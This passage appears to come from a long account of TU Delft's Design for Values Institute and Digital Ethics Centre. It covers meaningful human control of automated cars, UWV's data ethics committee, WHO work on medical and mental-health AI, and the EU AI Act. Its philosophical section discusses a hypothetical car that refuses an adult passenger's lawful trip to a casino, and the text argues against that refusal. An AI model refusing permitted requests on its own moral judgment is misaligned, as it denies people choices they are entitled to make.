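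The behavioural scientists held a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars. The examiners also thought that monitoring should not be a key task for drivers, because it takes extensive training and a temperament that not everyone has. The group was small, but examiners know better than most what ordinary drivers can learn. If they are right, better instruction alone will not make a car like the Tesla safe.

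The pandemic prevented a large simulator study of how personality affects driving with automation, so two researchers tested the set-up on themselves. Most of the other applications were desk research and computer simulations, including one of a car learning to overtake a cyclist. The project therefore showed how to apply the conditions, but not that applying them prevents accidents. Its findings reached policymakers. Santoni de Sio was rapporteur of the European Commission's expert group on the ethics of self-driving cars, and his team reports that its work informed Dutch legislation on experiments with such vehicles.

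### AiTech and four design properties

In 2018, TU Delft started AiTech, a broader initiative to study how to design systems under meaningful human control. Thirteen of its researchers, including Van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp, proposed four properties that such systems should have. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) illustrates these properties with cars and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews from their words, voices and facial expressions.

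- **A moral operating domain.** Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which automation can work. Designers should also specify where and how a system ought to work. For hiring, this means considering the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in how they present themselves.
- **Compatible representations.** People and software need compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. If "teamwork" means one thing to the employer and another to the software, the scores will mislead.
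- **Ability and authority to match responsibility.** Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who merely signs off the software's recommendations has the authority to decide but may have lost the ability to judge.
- **Links between human decisions and the system's actions.** People should know that they are responsible when they make a morally significant decision, and others should be able to trace an outcome back to it. If the software rejects an applicant, the records should show who chose the passing score.

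The group brainstormed these properties across disciplines and did not test them on working systems. The properties are still much easier to use than the two original conditions, because a company can check whether it keeps such records or whether its managers have time to watch the interviews. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also say that people must be free to decide that AI is unacceptable in some contexts, a choice that Van de Poel's hierarchy of values does not cover.

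### The Research Handbook and the Centre

In 2024 Santoni de Sio, Van den Hoven and four other editors published the *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It covers philosophy, law and engineering, with applications that include transport, decision support, medicine and the military. The editors did not try to settle on one definition, and one chapter is about whether there can be too much human control.

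In their introduction, Abbink and colleagues describe a crash that shows why the subject involves both lawyers and engineers. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, when the car did not brake in time and the operator did not intervene. They note that the court found only the operator liable, although the US transport safety board also blamed the company's weak safety culture. They think the state's regulator arguably shared responsibility too.

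On 1 October 2024 the university launched the Centre for Meaningful Human Control. Its scientific director is David Abbink, and its co-directors at the launch were Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and Arkady Zgonnikov, according to *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024), a notice from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society. All three had worked on the four properties. TU Delft's *Meaningful Human Control Center* says the Centre combines the expertise of AiTech and the driving project and connects researchers with practitioners.

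Researchers still disagree about how to apply the idea. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), Simeon Calvert, a traffic engineer from the driving project, observes that interpretations have been diverging. He reviewed work on defence, driving and healthcare and proposed a framework for any autonomous system. It covers people at every distance from the machine, whereas he found that one framework for weapons considered only the operator. Calvert built his framework from the literature, so it too needs trials on real systems.

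### Veluwenkamp's objection

Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous because "reasons" can mean motivating or normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as a belief that it will rain together with a wish to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe reasons as intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons.

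Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake. A drug addict acts on motives all the time, but Fischer and Ravizza say he is not in control, since he cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. For their theory to support the tracking condition, the condition must concern normative reasons too.

This creates a further problem, because many moral theories hold that normative reasons are the same for everyone. For a classical utilitarian, if preventing a crash is a reason for the car's operator to act, it is equally a reason for its designer. The operator then has no separate set of reasons for the car to track, so finding out which reasons it tracks cannot show who is responsible. This conclusion depends on all reasons being shared, and some do not seem to be, such as a reason to visit someone because she is one's own mother. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams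 for firefighting* omits the condition that all reasons are shared when it restates the argument.

Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders could deny that all reasons are shared, which would put them at odds with many moral theories. They could define tracking in terms of motives, but then they could no longer draw support from Fischer and Ravizza's work. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, which is the option he prefers.

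The best reply comes from Kozlovski, who is also at Delft. He imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. All the normative reasons count against the trip, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Kozlovski concludes that a system should sometimes respond to motives that are not good reasons.

The example shows that a car must detect what its passenger wants, but Veluwenkamp can accept that. People have a normative reason to let adults choose their own destinations, even when they choose badly, and the gambler's wish counts because of that reason. No such reason supports a passenger's wish to run over a neighbour's flower bed, so the car should ignore it. Normative reasons should therefore determine how much weight a motive receives.

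Veluwenkamp's preferred solution also works for the case of a commander who orders an unlawful attack. Her weapon does not respond to the normative reasons against the attack, so on his reading it fails the tracking condition. She is still responsible, because she understands the weapon and her part in using it. It therefore seems best to use tracking to judge whether a system behaves well and tracing to judge who is responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues would give up little by accepting this, since they already say that their theory does not determine how much responsibility each person bears.

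Kozlovski adds a difficulty for either reading. Sometimes the reasons favour neither option and the options are not equally good either, as when someone must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. A system that gives career advice could track every relevant reason and still have no basis for recommending one. Its designers could make it choose anyway, but the user might then mistake an arbitrary choice for a reasoned one. It would be better for the system to report that the reasons do not settle the choice and leave the decision to the user.

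### Santoni de Sio's move to Eindhoven

Santoni de Sio left Delft in 2024, the year he published the book *Human Freedom in the Age of AI*. He is now a full professor in the Philosophy and Ethics group at Eindhoven University of Technology. The joint ethics centre 4TU.Ethics lists him on his profile page as a full member under Eindhoven and as part of its management team.

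## The institute's second term and the Digital Ethics Centre, 2022–2026

Van den Hoven stayed in Delft when Santoni de Sio left, but by then he no longer directed the institute. In May 2022 TU Delft launched the Digital Ethics Centre on Van den Hoven's initiative, to work with public bodies and companies on the ethics of AI and other digital technology. On 22 December 2022 the Delft Design for Values Institute announced that the university's Executive Board had extended it for 2023–2027 and appointed Ibo van de Poel as scientific director.

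Some biographies are out of date, including Stanford HAI's, which calls Van den Hoven the institute's scientific director, a post he held only until the end of 2022. He is now scientific director of the Digital Ethics Centre, according to *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*, a World Health Organization profile.

The institute continued alongside the centre. The institute covers everything its five faculties design, from housing to water systems, and mainly brings together researchers within the university. The centre focuses on digital technology and works on problems that outside partners bring.

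### The Digital Ethics Centre and its partners

The centre aims to translate ethical values into design requirements that engineers, policymakers and regulators can use, according to TU Delft's *Delft Digital Ethics Centre*. Its researchers study Design for Values methods, moral values such as fairness and privacy, and "epistemic" values, which concern knowledge. For example, they ask what people need to know to contest an automated decision.

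At the launch, the centre asked whether transparency means the same thing in the pharmaceutical industry as in recruitment. It probably doesn't, because a medicines regulator may need the data behind a program's prediction, while a rejected job applicant needs to know what counted against her.

Stefan Buijsman, the managing director, works on explainability, or what people should be able to learn about how an AI system reached its output. When researchers from Luxembourg visited in June 2025, he spoke about why accuracy is not enough, according to the University of Luxembourg's *ULIDE meets DDEC to explore BeNeLux collaboration on Digital Ethics* (2025). His colleagues spoke about responsibility for automated harm and about "dark patterns", interfaces that manipulate their users.

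Much of the work with partners is doctoral research. TU Delft's *Applied Projects* describes a four-year study with the province of Zuid-Holland, in which Joost Mollen asks what rules should govern digital technology that companies and governments test in "living labs". Antonia Sattlegger is working with ICTU, a government IT organisation, to study who is responsible when an AI system advises an official. A project with the Ministry of Defence concerns meaningful human control of autonomous weapons.

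Van den Hoven also announced at the launch that the centre would work with banks on using AI to detect suspicious transactions without violating privacy or equality. No bank appears among the projects that TU Delft later featured, so it is unclear what came of this plan. The work with UWV, the Dutch agency that administers unemployment and disability benefits, is much better documented.

### Data ethics at the benefits agency UWV

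When Van den Hoven explained why UWV needed help, he mentioned the failures of the tax authority, which had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In April 2022, a month before the centre opened, UWV set up a Data Ethics Committee with him as chair, according to TU Delft's *News & Events*. The committee belongs to UWV and may give advice without being asked. UWV also agreed with TU Delft to create a doctoral post on data ethics in social security, the Dutch trade magazine Computable reported.

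The committee helped review seven applications in its first year and a half, according to UWV's *Stand van zaken en governance Commissie Data Ethiek* (2024), a paper for the agency's board. These included a job-application scan, an assistant for medical reports and a tool named "Culpably Unemployed". Dutch law lets UWV refuse unemployment benefit to people who are to blame for losing their jobs, so a mistake about blame could cost someone their income.

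The committee considers whether each tool is proportionate and protects public values and human rights, and whether another solution would serve the purpose better. Because it considers alternatives, the committee can conclude that UWV should not build the tool.

The committee asked the consultancy KPMG to evaluate its first year. In September 2023 KPMG reported that everyone involved thought a careful ethical process was important and that most valued the discussions. But they found the committee's purpose, the scope of its reviews and the timetable unclear, and did not know whether its advice was binding.

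UWV's management then proposed a procedure for disagreements. Each application has an "owner" within the agency. If the owner rejects the committee's advice, the owner and the committee discuss it with the responsible board member. If they still disagree, the full board takes up the question. The advice is therefore not strictly binding.

One weakness of the proposal is that the owner is also responsible for the ethical impact assessment on which the committee bases its advice. An owner who forgets how a tool affects people with poor Dutch will probably leave them out of the assessment. The committee can raise issues with the board on its own initiative, but only if it hears of them. UWV also planned regular contact between the committee and UWV's council of clients, who may notice what the owner missed.

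UWV named the seven tools but did not disclose what the committee had advised or whether any of the tools changed. The case therefore shows that ethical review became a regular part of the agency's procedures, but not that claimants were treated any better. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament, asked the government whether a discontinued UWV model for monitoring fraud could have discriminated indirectly. The questions do not establish that the model did, or that the committee had reviewed it.

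The committee also looks after UWV's Data Ethics Compass, a set of principles that the agency published before the committee existed. Some are specific enough to guide a designer. For example, UWV promises not to use a tool that it cannot explain clearly, even if the tool seems effective. Its promise to treat people differently only on "justified grounds" is much vaguer, because an engineer would still need to know which grounds are justified.

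Statistical measures of fairness are more exact, but they can be too abstract. In *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, part of the centre's research with UWV, Wielinga argues that the philosopher Michael Walzer's theory of complex equality can help. The theory holds that different social goods call for different principles of distribution. Suppose a program wrongly selects 5% of men and 5% of women. By a statistical measure, the program is equally fair whether it selects people for job coaching or for a fraud investigation. But wrongly offered coaching wastes an afternoon, while a wrongful investigation may frighten an innocent person for months. Designers therefore need to know what they are distributing before they can judge which errors matter most.

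In March 2023 the Dutch cabinet approved a similar committee to advise the Ministry of Finance and its tax, customs and benefits services on risk models and algorithms. Van den Hoven became a member, according to TU Delft's *News & Events*.

### Military AI and the World Health Organization

The centre coordinated the academic forum at REAIM, a conference on responsible AI in the military domain that the Netherlands hosted on 15 and 16 February 2023. Researchers at the forum discussed the legal, ethical and technical problems of military AI. In 2024, Van den Hoven joined the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

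The centre's links with WHO began before the centre had any official status. Van den Hoven contributed to WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health and to its later guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. In November 2022, the centre and WHO held a workshop in Delft on Design for Values in medical AI.

On 6 March 2025 the centre became a WHO collaborating centre on AI for health governance, meaning an outside institution that WHO designates to support its work. According to the announcement quoted in MLO's *WHO partnership for AI ethics* (2025), WHO expected the centre to research priority topics, advise on guidance and policy, and help with regional and national workshops.

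4TU's *TU Delft becomes WHO Collaborating Centre on AI healthcare governance* (2025) cites Dutch research showing that only 2% of AI innovations in healthcare are in use. It notes that many fit poorly with practice or fail to win over staff.

The centre works on such problems with Erasmus MC, the university hospital in Rotterdam. Buijsman leads a joint Convergence Centre on Responsible AI in Healthcare with Michel van Genderen of Erasmus MC and Evert Stamhuis of Erasmus University, according to the Delft Digital Ethics Centre's *WHO Designation Ceremony* (2025). Van den Hoven co-directs a separate lab with the hospital and the software company SAS. SAS can contribute technical knowledge, but it also sells data analysis software, so it has an interest in finding that hospitals can use such software responsibly.

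### The workshop on AI and mental health

Many people, especially the young, now seek emotional support from chatbots that were not designed or tested for that purpose. On 29 January 2026 the centre held an online meeting of more than 30 experts to discuss the risks. The meeting was an official event ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India. The experts recommended that governments, health systems and industry treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, according to WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026). They also wanted developers to design support tools with clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness.

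Their most demanding recommendation was to monitor the effects of all generative AI on mental health, including products not sold as therapy. Holly Coole of the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator explained one reason this is difficult. Mondai's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* (2026) reports that British regulators consider the maker's intended purpose and claims, as well as the tool's marketing and actual use, when deciding whether it counts as a medical device. If they relied on claims alone, a company could avoid the rules by making none, even if thousands of teenagers confided in its chatbot.

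The experts suggested measuring social connectedness, depressive symptoms, proper referral in a crisis and long-term emotional dependence. These measures are sensible but can mislead without a comparison group. If heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people, the chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more. Claudi Bockting, a clinical psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, called for independent funding to test the effects.

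The organisers plan to use the results in a roadmap for WHO and others. In March 2026 TU Delft also hosted a preparatory meeting for a worldwide consortium of collaborating centres on AI for health. WHO evidently trusts the Delft centre to bring experts together, but it is too early to tell whether governments or chatbot companies will follow their advice.

### The institute's themes and interest groups

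Under Van de Poel, the institute's goals for 2023–2027 were to consolidate its position as an international leader, win outside funding for interdisciplinary research, integrate Design for Values into degree programmes and become more visible through an annual theme.

The first theme, in 2023–2024, was justice. The institute held lectures on energy, cities and AI, ran a workshop on climate justice, and gave an award for the best student thesis, according to its *Design for Justice (2023-2024)*. It also published a *White Paper* by Rocco de Campos Pereira and Moreno Inglés (2024), which introduces the subject to a wide audience.

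In 2024–2025 the institute turned to human autonomy, asking how designers could deal with risks such as manipulation by AI without giving up the benefits of autonomous technology. That year's work included another *White Paper* by Pesch, Van de Poel and colleagues (2025) and a course for doctoral students. It ended with a conference on 18 June 2025, where the main speaker was Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who studies how governments and companies influence people's choices.

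The Delft Design for Values Institute says it chooses a theme every academic year, but its *Annual Themes* lists none after 2025. It seems to have shifted its effort to special interest groups, in which researchers from different faculties work on one subject for longer. The seven groups cover justice, dignity, good influence, mental wellbeing, education, Europe's strategic autonomy and the EU AI Act. This is probably better for research than changing the subject every year, but outsiders are less likely to notice the groups than a single theme.

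The AI Act group, SIG-AI-ACT, wants to translate the law's principles into technical requirements for AI systems. Megha Khosla and Masoud Mansoury, both computer scientists, coordinate it with Helma Torkamaan of TPM. The group formed in 2025 and held its kick-off meeting on 6 March 2026. It plans to produce a technical specification, which its members will keep up to date, and tools for developers and auditors.

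The Act requires, for example, that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, but an engineer needs to know how long a reviewer should have for each case and what the screen should show. The Act also helps Design for Values with the old problem of who should decide which values count, since elected legislators have more authority to do so than designers. But legislators can leave out important values, so a system that complies with the Act may still be morally unacceptable.

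The dignity group held its first workshop on 7 October 2026, on cases from education, public transport and migration. The organisers acknowledged that people have no shared understanding of what dignity means in practice, so the group has to start with that question. On a train, dignity may mean that a wheelchair user can board without asking for help. In an asylum interview, it may mean that the official listens. A single list of requirements would probably fit neither case well.

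In 2026 the institute also tried to reach people outside the university. After a research day for members on 5 March, it held an event on digital autonomy for policymakers in The Hague on 9 June, according to the Delft Design for Values Institute's *Design for Values impact day* (2026). Digital autonomy usually means a country's or continent's independence from foreign technology, which differs from the personal autonomy of the 2024–2025 theme. Digital autonomy does not necessarily protect personal autonomy, since a European social network could manipulate its users just as effectively as an American one.

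### Outside funding

The clearest funding success is a grant from NWO's 2025 round, awarded to Van de Poel, James Hutton and Pieter Desmet for "Moral Experiences and Design for Values". They will study how people affected by a technology experience it emotionally and morally, and use the results to improve design methods and develop a toolkit, according to the institute's *NWO Funding Awarded for Moral Experiences and Design for Values*.

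The project addresses a problem left over from the first term, which is that designers often cannot tell whether a finished product realises the values they intended. People's experiences can reveal faults that designers miss. For example, a patient may feel humiliated by a monitoring device that meets every safety and privacy requirement. But an applicant rejected by a biased program may never suspect the bias and so have nothing to report. Designers will therefore need to check the program's decisions as well as ask people about their experiences.

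Small grants from the institute also helped researchers win larger ones. The seed project Apples & Oysters, which helps people weigh competing values when they renovate housing, received follow-up funding for work with apartment owners' associations. Another seed project, on critical raw materials, laid the groundwork for an NWO-funded initiative with Indigenous organisations. The institute announced funding for AMBITIONS, a project on speeding up change in the built environment by aligning values.

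This is reasonable progress, although the institute gave no amounts in these announcements. The money also generally goes to particular researchers, as Van de Poel's earlier European grant did. It is hard to know how many of them would have won funding without the institute, but the seed projects are the best evidence that it made a difference.

### Teaching

Progress in teaching is harder to see. The institute's education group began a series of meetings for lecturers on 31 March 2026, in the fourth year of the five-year term. At the first meeting, Pim van der Male presented a portfolio in which mechanical engineering students reflect on values and responsibility throughout their studies. Mechanical Engineering is not one of the institute's five faculties, so interest in the subject has spread beyond them. Because the portfolio lasts the whole degree, it could also reach students who would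 never choose an ethics elective.

At a later session, Maurits Ertsen discussed Q-sorting, a technique in which people rank a set of statements. He had used it to compare what civil engineering students and outsiders think engineering should focus on over the next ten years. The exercise is useful for students who assume that everyone shares their priorities, because they can see where people disagree, but the lecturer still has to help them judge which priorities are justified.

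These are good ways to teach, but neither shows how many degree programmes now include Design for Values. The Delft Design for Values Institute has kept its original aim of reaching everyone at the university. A survey of compulsory courses would show how far the institute is from that aim, but it does not appear to have published one.

### International reach

The institute's claim to international leadership is the hardest to test. It funds a 2025–2027 project on good influence at a German university, according to UTN's *Design for Good Influence*. It also planned to introduce a second edition of the 2015 Handbook to its members on 1 December 2026, according to the Delft Design for Values Institute's *Design for Values Impact Day* (2026). The Handbook probably did the most to make the Delft approach known abroad, so a new edition may matter more than any single event.

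Anna Melnyk, who led the project on raw materials, worked with the Indigenous organisation MABIKAs Foundation and an Ecuadorian arts collective. The exchanges with the artists informed a new set of Envisioning Cards, which prompt designers to think about values. The new cards cover subjects such as colonial history and the extraction of raw materials.

The cards are useful because designers can overlook stakeholders who live far away. A team designing an electric bus for Rotterdam may consult passengers, drivers and neighbours and meet every sustainability requirement, yet never think of the villagers on another continent whose water is polluted by the mine that supplies the battery. A card can remind the designers of the villagers, but it cannot give the villagers any power over the decision.

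### Evaluation and the period after 2027

No outside evaluation of the institute's second term appears to be public. The evidence comes largely from the institute's own announcements, and organisations tend to announce only the grants they win. Outside evidence is somewhat better for the Digital Ethics Centre, which has a WHO designation. KPMG's review was also independent, but it concerned UWV's committee, not the centre.

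Van den Hoven and Buijsman still led the centre in early 2026. Van de Poel was still one of the institute's key people and helped organise the June event, and no successor has been announced. The institute's current term ends in 2027, and as of December 2026 there was no public decision on another extension. The AI Act group plans to finish its work on 31 December 2027.
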